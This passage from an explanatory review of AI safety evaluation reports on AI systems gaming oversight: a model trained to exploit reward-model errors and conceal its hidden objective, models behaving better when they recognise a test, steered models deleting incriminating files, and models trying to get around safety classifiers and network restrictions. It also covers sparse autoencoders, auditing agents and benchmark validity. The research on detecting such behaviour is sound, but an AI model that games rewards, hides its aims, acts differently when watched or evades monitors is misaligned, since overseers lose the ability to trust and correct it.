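| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples are "yes" | No average gain from adding them |
| Noisy labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | Worse on average than logistic regression |
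| Shifted data | Test texts differ in kind from training texts | Worse on average than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the team couldn't use it to choose a method. They instead compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression.

One of the eight shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. The latent detected a narrower concept than the researchers wanted, but this didn't show in the English data.

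An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers on one dataset. It used latents from the whole prompt instead of only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on a random sample of their tasks, the share on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built a stronger baseline that also used the whole prompt and learned which tokens to weight most heavily, and the SAEs' share fell to 8.7%. These percentages represent only a few tasks, but someone who stopped before testing the stronger baseline would have reported a success for SAEs.

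### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods could steer a model towards a concept, as well as recognise it as a classifier does. It used 500 concepts per layer, for two layers in each of two Gemma models. The concepts came from automated descriptions of SAE latents, so each one supposedly had its own latent. For each concept, another language model wrote 144 training texts, half of which expressed the concept, and about 72 test texts. Some of the test texts used a related word in a different sense.

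For steering, a language model judged each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero overall. A method therefore gets no credit for mentioning baseball in every sentence if it ignores the question. These are some of the average results:

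| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means, a very simple method, beat SAEs at both jobs. Researchers average the activations for texts with the concept, subtract the average for texts without it, and use the result as a direction.

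The two SAE rows help to explain the poor detection score. When Wu and colleagues chose a latent using the labelled examples instead of the descriptions, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable latent usually existed but choosing by description had missed it. They accept that poor descriptions partly explain the SAEs' results. But counting words did almost as well without looking inside the model, so we can't learn much about the model's concepts from this detection task.

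Better detection didn't produce better steering. The latents chosen with labels steered no better than the others, and the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs. A direction can separate two groups of texts without influencing the model's output.

Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train models to follow instructions. It is still the right baseline when someone wants a model to write about baseball, since they can just ask. It would be less suitable when asking would spoil the result, such as when researchers want to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

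Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They matched latents to the tags that users put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. For example, a latent is labeled "baseball" if it is often active in posts with that tag and seldom in others. After screening out latents that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches. With these labels, SAE steering on several forums came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though prompting still did better. They sensibly left four of the forums and one of the two layers out of the tuning.

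But the comparison with LoRA isn't fair. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen scored SAEs on concepts they had selected because a latent matched them well. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, possibly because their labels were simpler, so LoRA might have too. The study still gives good evidence that well-chosen latents can steer much better than AxBench suggested. But someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't swap it for one that a latent matches well.

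### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to AI safety, recognising when a user wants help doing harm. They used it to test their prediction, mentioned earlier, that SAE classifiers would generalise better to unfamiliar data. They reasoned that a classifier with only a few latents would have less opportunity to learn misleading cues.

The classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are phrases meant to get past a model's safety training. Other prompts included a harmful request but asked only for something harmless, such as the number of words in the request. The test prompts used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that didn't appear in training.

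The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent did worse. Classifiers using five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar data, the opposite of the prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat transcripts narrowed the gap but did not close it. Linear probes also did slightly worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

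The linear probe was already almost perfect on this task, so SAEs had little room to do better. While inspecting the SAE latents, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. All the harmful prompts in the training data were instructions, so a question mark was a sign that a prompt was harmless. The team removed this cue and others like it, which gave the linear probe cleaner training data too. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the texts that most activated a linear probe.

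Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change in research direction. The team reduced its SAE work because other attempts to use SAEs had also failed, including those on AxBench and the 113 datasets, and the successes were mostly in narrow or contrived settings.

### What a defeat says about the features

A linear probe can learn any direction in the activation space, and it uses labels to find the one that best separates the examples. The SAE classifier is trained on the same labels, but it can only combine a few directions that the SAE learned without them. It could therefore perform worse than the probe even if every latent were one of the model's own features.

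Suppose harmful intent isn't a single feature in the model but the sum of 100 independent features that vary by equal amounts. A perfect SAE dictionary would have one latent for each feature. A classifier restricted to 16 of those latents would have a correlation of only 0.4 with harmful intent (16 / √(16 × 100)), while a linear probe with enough data could learn the whole sum. The SAE classifier would do worse than the probe, even with a perfect dictionary, because the researchers' concept doesn't match any single feature in the model.

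Marks, who works at Anthropic, made a similar objection in an exchange with the DeepMind team. He argued that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce classifiers that generalise better to new data. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, a claim that has little to do with SAEs. Nanda replied that he would have accepted a result slightly worse than the probe's, but that a large gap suggested SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He acknowledged that harmful intent might not be a true concept in the model.

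Both arguments have some force. The negative results clearly make it less likely that SAEs are the best tool for detecting known concepts. They are much weaker evidence against the latents being the model's own concepts, and how weak depends on whether a classifier using the model's true concepts would have outperformed the other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues accept this limit and say that even a basis of true features might help a classifier only mildly.

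The "living room" failure is more informative than the average scores because it gives evidence about what the latent represents. The model might have separate features for the English and French phrases, in which case the latent is correct, or one feature for both, which the SAE has split or absorbed. Researchers could test this by steering the model with the English latent on French text and checking whether the effect carries over.

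### Known and unknown concepts

These results fit Nanda's conclusion that SAEs are better at suggesting hypotheses than at detecting known concepts. The DeepMind team learned about the question marks from an SAE latent. Rajamanoharan, another member of the team, compares SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups that a person then has to interpret. He no longer expects SAEs to reveal the directions a model uses, and he thinks it is unclear whether they suggest better hypotheses than methods that need no access to the model's internals.

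Discovery is harder to score than detection because researchers can't decide in advance which discovery will count as correct, and because they are likely to remember the latent that exposed a flaw better than the hundreds that led nowhere. A fair test would give one group an SAE and another a simpler tool, and time how long each takes to find flaws that only the organisers know about. The question-mark discovery was about the dataset, so it is only weak evidence about the model's concepts.

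Marks describes another kind of job, in which researchers know the concept but have no data that isolates it. In the biased classifier described earlier, for example, every doctor in the training texts was a man. Someone who suspected the problem could remove the latents that seem to represent gender, and wouldn't need to collect any examples of female doctors. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in jobs like this one, and puts only about 35% of it in discovering problems that nobody anticipated. But deleting gendered words also did well on a version of this task, and he says this makes him less confident that the SAE technique will work in harder cases. Another participant in the discussion asked whether the situation would arise in practice, since researchers could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

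### The auditing game

The best-known positive result for SAEs comes from a 2025 test in which Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The objective involved reward models, which imitate human ratings and score a language model's answers during training. Anthropic first trained the language model on invented documents about 52 supposed errors that reward models make, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal this. The model also began to exploit the other five, as well as new errors described in a prompt. This is good evidence that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, rather than 47 separate habits.

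To win, a team had to attribute the model's behaviour to these errors and list more than 90% of them. The key step was finding the invented documents, which made up only one in 10,000 of the pre-training texts the teams received.

| Team | Access | How it found the answer | Hours until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | A latent for errors in reward models | 1.5 | 1.5 |
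| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | Prompting attacks, then a similar latent | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model, training data, no SAEs | Prompting attacks, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Didn't find it | 14+ | 70+ |

Teams 1 and 2 both had SAEs. Team 1 was faster than team 3, which seems to favour SAEs, but team 2 was slower. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team. On the first morning, one member in New York found the answer before most of the team's Californian members were awake, and Anthropic split the team so that the others could continue. Team 1's time is therefore that of the fastest member, and team 2 consisted of people who hadn't yet seen the answer, so neither time is typical of what SAEs contribute.

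Of the four teams, only team 4 lost, and it was the only one that couldn't search the training data. This suggests that access to the data mattered more than SAEs, although team 4 also lacked direct access to the model's weights.

Anthropic later tried simpler ways to find the same documents. One was to search the training data for texts similar in meaning to the prompts that had activated the revealing latents. This worked for some prompts but failed for others where the SAE had succeeded. The researchers already knew the answer when they ran these searches, so they couldn't be sure an auditor would have thought of the same queries.

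The winning latent shows that an SAE can lead an investigator to a hidden objective, but a latent can do that without being a unit the model itself uses. Researchers could test whether the model uses this latent when it adds chocolate to a recipe by suppressing the latent while the model answers ordinary requests. If the latent is the single unit the model uses for the objective, suppressing it should weaken all 52 behaviours together, including the five the model was never trained to perform, and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

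### Auditing agents

Four human teams are too few to compare tools precisely, and a team that has solved the game can't play it again. Language-model agents can start from scratch each time, so researchers can give them different sets of tools and measure how often each set leads to success. With 100 runs per set, an increase in the success rate from 13% to 26% would be more than two standard errors.

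In 2025, Anthropic researchers built an agent that could chat with the suspect model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, it solved the auditing game in 13% of runs, and the rate rose to 42% when the researchers pooled findings from many runs. Pooling may have helped mainly by giving the agent more chances to succeed. If runs are independent, even four of them have a 43% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴).

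*AuditBench* applies this approach to its 56 models, whose implanted behaviours fall into 14 categories, such as excessive deference to users. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an investigator agent 13 combinations of tools. They found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the agent find the behaviour. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, couldn't separate useful results from noise, or failed to turn evidence into a hypothesis.

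A low success rate can therefore come from the agent rather than the tool. Researchers need to measure separately whether the tool's output contains the answer and whether an auditor using the tool finds it. The second measurement matters for choosing a tool today, and the first gives a better idea of what a more capable auditor could do with the same tool.

Other interpretability tools have had mixed results. One is the natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words instead of using a fixed dictionary, an approach mentioned earlier. Researchers report in Anthropic's interpretability publication, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that agents with this tool outperformed baselines at auditing a deliberately misaligned model and could succeed without the model's training data.

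Anthropic also tested three tools that had each helped in earlier games played on fine-tuned models. Agents tried to explain a model's behaviour from a transcript, and some could also make five queries to its activations. None of the tools helped agents do better than they did with the transcript alone, across two target models and three families of agent. The tools sometimes returned relevant information, though. In one case, a natural-language autoencoder described the model as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the agent trace an error to misleading parameter names.

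### Planted flaws as ground truth

The models in these games are *model organisms*, which researchers train to have a known flaw. Because the flaw is known, researchers can count how often audits miss it. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, they can't tell whether the model has no flaw or the audit missed it.

If an auditor found the flaw in all 56 AuditBench models, the auditor's true miss rate could still be as high as about 5% (at 95% confidence), assuming each model is an independent case. But the models share 14 categories of behaviour, and if the categories are the independent cases, the limit rises to about 19%. Both limits apply only to flaws like the planted ones.

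A test of auditing should count false alarms as well as misses, because an auditor who declares every model dangerous will never miss a flaw. Anthropic therefore included two harmless models in a later blind audit, alongside three that it had trained to sabotage work inside the company. A human auditor working with an AI agent had to say which were which. Tossing a coin for each model would give a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

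Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. In the auditing game, the training data stated the errors explicitly, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with access to the data. A natural flaw could develop from many small influences, with no document that describes it. The auditors also knew that something was wrong, while a real auditor would have to consider that the model might be fine. Team 1's successful prompt described an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors", a phrase based on the game's instructions.

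Other features of these games make them harder than real audits. Anthropic trained its model to resist questions about its objective, whereas a model with a natural flaw may not hide it. Some tools stopped helping when Anthropic moved to a different kind of test, which suggests that success on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. But the task also changed, so the type of flaw may not be the reason.

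Planting the same flaw in several ways would show whether a tool works only on flaws planted by one kind of training. Researchers could also use a natural flaw that developers discovered after releasing a model, and ask auditors who don't know about the flaw to examine the old version. This would be difficult with AI auditors, whose training data may describe the flaw.

### Testing the model's concepts through a job

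Researchers could design usefulness tests to provide better evidence about a model's own concepts. They could start with a model whose features they know, as Kantamneni and colleagues suggest doing with models trained on board games. They would then compare a linear probe with a classifier built from the true features, testing both on unfamiliar data. If the classifier did no better than the probe, an SAE doing worse than a probe on the same kind of task would be no evidence against its latents. If the classifier did much better, the SAE's worse performance would suggest that it had missed the true features.

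A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested predicting the model's future behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of a label chosen by people. If the model represents harm slightly differently from how we define it, latents that match the model's representation should have a better chance on this task. A linear probe trained on refusals would still be a strong baseline, so researchers should also test both methods on interventions absent from their training data, such as strengthening one concept and weakening another.

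If the SAE won, it would also need to be compared with other dictionaries, such as the partly random SAEs from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and a dictionary that reconstructs the activations equally well with different units. If these did the job just as well, the SAE's success would not depend on having found the model's own features. If the SAE's latents predicted the effects of new interventions better than every other dictionary, across many tasks and several random seeds, that would be strong evidence that they are close to the units the model uses.

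## Ruling out general capability and test awareness as the cause of a good score

When developers score whole models for safety, a good result can also have other explanations. A more capable model may do better because it understands the questions, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere. Either could raise the score without changing how the model behaves in real use.

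### Comparing a score with other measures

Psychologists look for such explanations by checking the two requirements described earlier, convergent and discriminant validity: a score should agree more with other measures of the same property than with measures of different ones. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both at once, by measuring several properties with several methods each. Suppose researchers test 30 models for honesty and for general knowledge, using a multiple-choice exam and graded conversations for each. These invented correlations show two ways the honesty exam could turn out:

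| Honesty exam compared with | If it measures honesty | If it measures exam skill |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty in conversations | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Knowledge exam | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Knowledge in conversations | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In the right-hand column, scores on the honesty exam agree far better with scores on the knowledge exam than with the other measure of honesty, so a developer shouldn't use the honesty exam to claim that a model is honest.

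Two measurements that use the same judge can agree and both be wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this concern about the system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. Most of the evaluators in those tests were models from the same family as the model being tested, so they may share its assumptions.

### Correlating safety benchmarks with capability

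Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, turned the discriminant check into a routine for AI benchmarks. Their title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. The routine has four steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on a range of capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
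2. Rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Find the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differ most, using principal component analysis. Each model's value on this sum is its capability score.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark.

With only two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights would be about 0.71. A model 1 standard deviation above average on one and 0.6 on the other would get a capability score of about 1.13. With the 12 real benchmarks, the weighted sum captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores, so a single number describes their capability fairly well.

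Ren and colleagues applied the routine to two benchmarks used to measure alignment with human preferences. Scores on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. The correlation was 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and the math sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 0.815. Training compute predicted scores on both preference benchmarks about as well as capability did. Ren and colleagues concluded that these benchmarks largely measure capability, so a developer could present a bigger model as progress on alignment.

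The wide range of model capability probably contributed to these correlations. The weakest model named in the study has about half a billion parameters and struggles with almost any task, so it will rank low on nearly every benchmark. The correlations could be much weaker among models of similar capability, and most real choices are between such models. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

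### Agent-safety benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) ran similar checks on benchmarks for agents, which are models that act by using tools such as email. It tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks to see whether a developer choosing a model could use one benchmark's score in place of another's.

One benchmark, R-Judge, contains 571 records of agents at work, and the model has to label each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches) and precision (the share of its warnings that are correct). Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527:

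F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

This beats five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five can partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. The flaw also affects comparisons between real models. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 4% of them, yet its other published results imply an F1 of about 0.70. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, separates them clearly, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama.

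Whether R-Judge looks like a capability test also depends on the score used. Its balanced accuracy correlated at +0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while the share of safe records that models recognised as safe correlated at only +0.16. Researchers therefore need to check the capability correlation of the specific score they plan to report.

Low capability can make a model look safe too. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models but the second-lowest score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. We can't tell from the headline AgentHarm score how often Llama refused and how often it tried and failed.

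To look for convergent evidence, Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test of 50 forbidden requests, each presented with three kinds of jailbreak. They ranked 19 models on both tests and on their combined MMLU and GPQA scores. They then used the knowledge ranking to predict each safety ranking, and correlated the prediction errors for the two tests. For example, if a model is predicted to rank ninth for jailbreak safety but ranks fifth, only the four-place difference enters the correlation.

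The correlation was +0.72, with a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97. The interval is wide partly because the team resampled whole developers instead of individual models, since models from the same developer resemble one another. Knowledge had almost no correlation with jailbreak safety (+0.08), so it was unlikely to explain the agreement.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two tests agree about compliance with harmful requests, but decline to call this evidence of general safety. After the same adjustment, AgentHarm scores correlated at only +0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The +0.72 correlation also excludes two models that couldn't complete AgentHarm's tool-use procedure. If both had scored 0.90, the interval would have run from −0.22 to +0.90.

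The team also doesn't claim that safety scores are independent of ordinary competence. None of the three benchmarks with results for enough models helped predict success on simulated retail tasks once the team accounted for knowledge. But with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm in an early, small sample disappeared when more models were added. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models and +0.02 across 18.

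### Whether refusal is one property

Convergent and discriminant checks assume that there is a single property to measure. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested this assumption for the tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure refusal, but models now pass 92–94% of the items in three of them, which leaves too little variation to analyse. They analysed how 81 models did on 398 prompts from the fourth, HarmBench, where the average pass rate is 67%.

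If one tendency lies behind the results, a single number for each model should predict which prompts it passes. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, gives each model an ability θ and each prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a is 2 and b is 1, for instance, a model with an ability of 1 passes half the time and a model with an ability of 2 passes about 88% of the time. A version with several dimensions gives each model several abilities. Stewart and colleagues hid 20% of the results, fitted each version to the rest and measured how well it predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this for five random splits. Lower log-loss means better predictions, and the last column converts it into the average probability (a geometric mean) that each version gave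 to what actually happened:

| Version | Log-loss | Probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, best version tried | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities: direct requests, requests in a longer context, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one for each type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The version with three abilities beat the best single-ability version on every split. Copyright was the most distinct of the three abilities. It correlated with the other two at 0.45 and 0.60, while they correlated with each other at 0.79. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorised. A model that hasn't memorised a song can't reproduce its lyrics, so it passes without having to refuse.

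They then removed the copyright prompts and compared a one-ability model with a two-ability model. The two-ability model again did better on all five splits, but log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the average probability assigned to the actual outcomes from about 75% to 76%. The one-ability model was also a weak baseline, since its log-loss on the full data was 0.470, worse than both a simpler version and a more flexible one. Either of those might have closed the gap. Stewart and colleagues accept that this result doesn't establish two separate properties. The evidence that HarmBench combines refusal with memorisation is much stronger than the evidence that refusal itself has several parts.

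Their other test, called *differential item functioning*, checks whether models with the same overall ability but different developers perform differently on individual prompts. For example, one developer's models might be better at refusing copyright requests and another's at refusing dangerous ones, even if their total scores are the same. Stewart and colleagues grouped 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands of ability and compared the developers within each band. They used simulation to set the threshold for flagging a prompt, so that if developers made no difference, there would be a 5% chance of flagging one or more prompts.

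The test flagged 13 prompts when it matched models on a single ability, but only one when it matched them separately on direct requests, requests in context and copyright. We would expect this drop if combining different behaviours into one score had created most of the differences. But the separate ability estimates come from the same prompts, so they could also hide real differences between developers.

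### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the 0%

A model that recognises a test can make its result unreliable, even when the test targets a single, well-defined property. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes 100 invented scenarios in which a model could do something harmful, such as deleting evidence against itself when nobody would notice. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action about 11% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, but more than 80% of its responses mentioned that it might be in a test.

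To find out whether this recognition caused the 0%, Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from it by subtracting several directions. For one direction, they took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". Other directions came from SAE latents, including one for fake or suspicious content.

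Subtracting any of the directions made the model mention tests less often. With some directions the model still never misbehaved, with most of the rest it misbehaved 1–5% of the time, and the highest rate was 8–9%. The control used ten random SAE latents at the same strength. These reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and produced no harmful actions, so the increase in misbehavior didn't come simply from disturbing the model.

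Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the rate rose from zero to a few per cent, compared with more than 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. The rate stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. The same treatment had a larger effect on an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that later training also improved the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to recognising tests.

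### Why 8% isn't the true rate

The 8% probably overstates the effect of steering, so it may not be the true rate behind the 0%. Like the best of 20 SAEs earlier, it is the highest of several results, and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the steering to make its effects as visible as possible without making the model incoherent. Both figures are also subject to sampling error. Eight harmful actions in 100 scenarios are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, and none in 100 with a rate of up to about 3%.

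Subtracting a direction may also change more than the model's recognition of tests. Anthropic can't rule out that some of the directions combine recognition with ethical behaviour. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually comes before such an action. Anthropic suggests the model may have taken every available action without considering the ethics, or the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

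The researchers might also have removed something that helps the model in real use. An employee who receives a strange instruction to delete files should be suspicious, whether or not it is a test. If the latent for suspicious content is active both in tests and in real use, subtracting it makes the model less careful than the one people use, and 8% could be too high. It could also be too low, because the steering may not have removed every sign that the scenarios were artificial.

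Researchers could check the steering method on a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained model organisms to act differently when they are being evaluated. If steering made such a model behave in a test as it does in ordinary use, this would be good evidence for the method. The check would be more convincing if researchers trained in the difference in several ways, since steering might reverse the effect of one kind of training but not another.

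### Evaluation awareness in 2026

Developers still have no reliable way to measure a model's awareness of being tested. They can easily count how often a model mentions being tested, but that rate can change independently of its ability to recognise tests. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned, unprompted, being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked directly whether a situation was a test, the newer model did no better than earlier ones.

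Models have mentioned being tested more often since then. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions evaluation significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though the company has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic also found significant awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos 5, released the same month, which the model didn't always state. Different measures can also show opposite trends. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the model mentioned evaluation more often than some of its predecessors on one measure and less often on another, and that Anthropic thinks the second measure is wrong.

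*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026) compared internal and stated awareness of being tested in six open models. Its internal measure came from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was told it was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. At its best layer, the measure separated real conversations from an honesty test with an AUC above 0.7 in every model (guessing gives 0.5). But another language model classified at least 93.9% of responses to the honesty test as showing no sign of awareness of being tested.

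The two measures hardly agreed on individual prompts, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19. In four of the six models, the internal measure did no better than a random direction. Stated awareness was so rare that it limited how high the correlations could be. When only 5% of responses contain any, even perfect agreement would give a rank correlation of about 0.38. The comparison with random directions doesn't have this problem, and it supports the conclusion that one measure can't replace the other.

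The internal measure may be detecting style and subject rather than test awareness. Real conversations differ from benchmark questions in both, and a direction that tracks those differences would separate the two groups. Heidari and colleagues used random directions as a control, but this doesn't rule out style, because a direction for style would also separate the groups better than a random one. A better comparison would use the same requests in both groups and change only whether the model had reason to think it was being tested.

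Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

### When capability really does make models safer

Capability and test awareness may make a model safer, but the methods above treat them as confounders. Ren and colleagues concede that safety and capability are linked, since a more capable system is less likely to cause accidents. If so, controlling for capability also removes some real safety from the score.

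If real safety had a correlation of 0.8 with capability, a perfect measure of safety would too, so it would look as suspect as MT-Bench. Subtracting everything that capability predicts from that measure would leave a score that has a correlation of only 0.6 with real safety (√(1 − 0.8²)). Capability alone would then be a better guide to which model is safest than the adjusted score.

The objection is right that an adjusted score shouldn't decide which model to use. But Ren and colleagues wanted to identify research that makes models safer than scaling alone would, and subtracting capability makes sense for that purpose. Even then, a correlation across existing models doesn't show what a particular method does to a model.

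How strongly capability correlates with safety seems to depend on the kind of safety. Wang and colleagues found that, across 21 models, more knowledgeable models were somewhat more likely to blackmail or leak in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and safe behaviour was −0.44, but it weakened to −0.16 across 40 models and averaged close to zero among models from the same developer. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety depending on the developer, so greater knowledge doesn't reliably come with this kind of safety. But knowledge tests measure only part of capability, and other abilities could correlate more strongly with safety.

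A correlation between safety scores and capability also can't show whether more capable models are safer or just better at giving the answers evaluators want. Evidence from ordinary use can help. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) calls it the company's most aligned model to date on its automated audit, ahead of Mythos 5. But when Anthropic monitored the models' work inside the company, both tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions at similar rates, which for Opus 5 meant fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The audit's ranking could still be right, because the audit covers many other behaviours, but it didn't show up in this part of the models' real work.

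Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability and safety results separately instead of combining them into a single score. A developer could publish the unadjusted safety score, its correlation with capability, and the score adjusted for capability. Someone choosing a model could then use the unadjusted score, and someone judging research could use the adjusted one.

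## Testing whether methods that raise the proxy also raise the target

Researchers often defend a safety metric by showing that models with better scores also do better on some other measure of safety. This supports using the metric to compare existing models, but it doesn't show that a training method that raises the score also makes a model safer, which researchers would need to show to justify optimising the score.

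### Correlation across models and the effect of a method

Suppose that the proxy and the target depend on the same general capability:

proxy = C + a

target = C + b

Suppose a model's proxy score is C + *a* and its target score is C + *b*, where C is the model's capability, *a* is the training method's effect on the proxy, and *b* is its effect on the target. All three are independent, C has a variance of 4, and *a* and *b* each have a variance of 1. The proxy and the target then each have a variance of 5. They share only C, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation across models is 4/5, or 0.8.

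Now suppose a team tries many methods on one model. C is constant, so the proxy varies only with *a* and the target only with *b*, and their correlation is 0. A method that raises the proxy by 2 points produces no gain in the target on average, although a line fitted across models would predict a gain of 1.6. Keeping the method with the best proxy score would, on average, improve the target no more than picking a method at random.

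A proxy can also be useful for comparing methods even when it is a poor guide to which developer's model is safer. For example, a grader that marks down long answers will give lower scores to models that write longer answers, whether or not they are less safe. But if two methods are tested on the same model, this bias affects both scores and cancels out of the comparison, unless one of the methods changes the length of the answers.

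### A proxy that improved while more patients died

Medical researchers have studied this problem the longest, because trials that wait for patients to die or relapse can take many years. They often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as tumour size, and use it to predict the outcome that matters to patients.

The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Irregular heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers are associated with death from heart disease, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. CAST tested whether suppressing these beats after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths. It admitted only patients whose irregular beats a drug could suppress, then randomly gave each patient the drug or a placebo. The organisers stopped testing the two drugs early because too many of the patients taking them were dying. The Heart Rhythm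 Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* gives the deaths over an average of 10 months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3% of the patients on one of the two drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on a placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should give neither drug to heart-attack patients whose irregular beats cause few or no symptoms, even though the drugs may suppress the beats at first.

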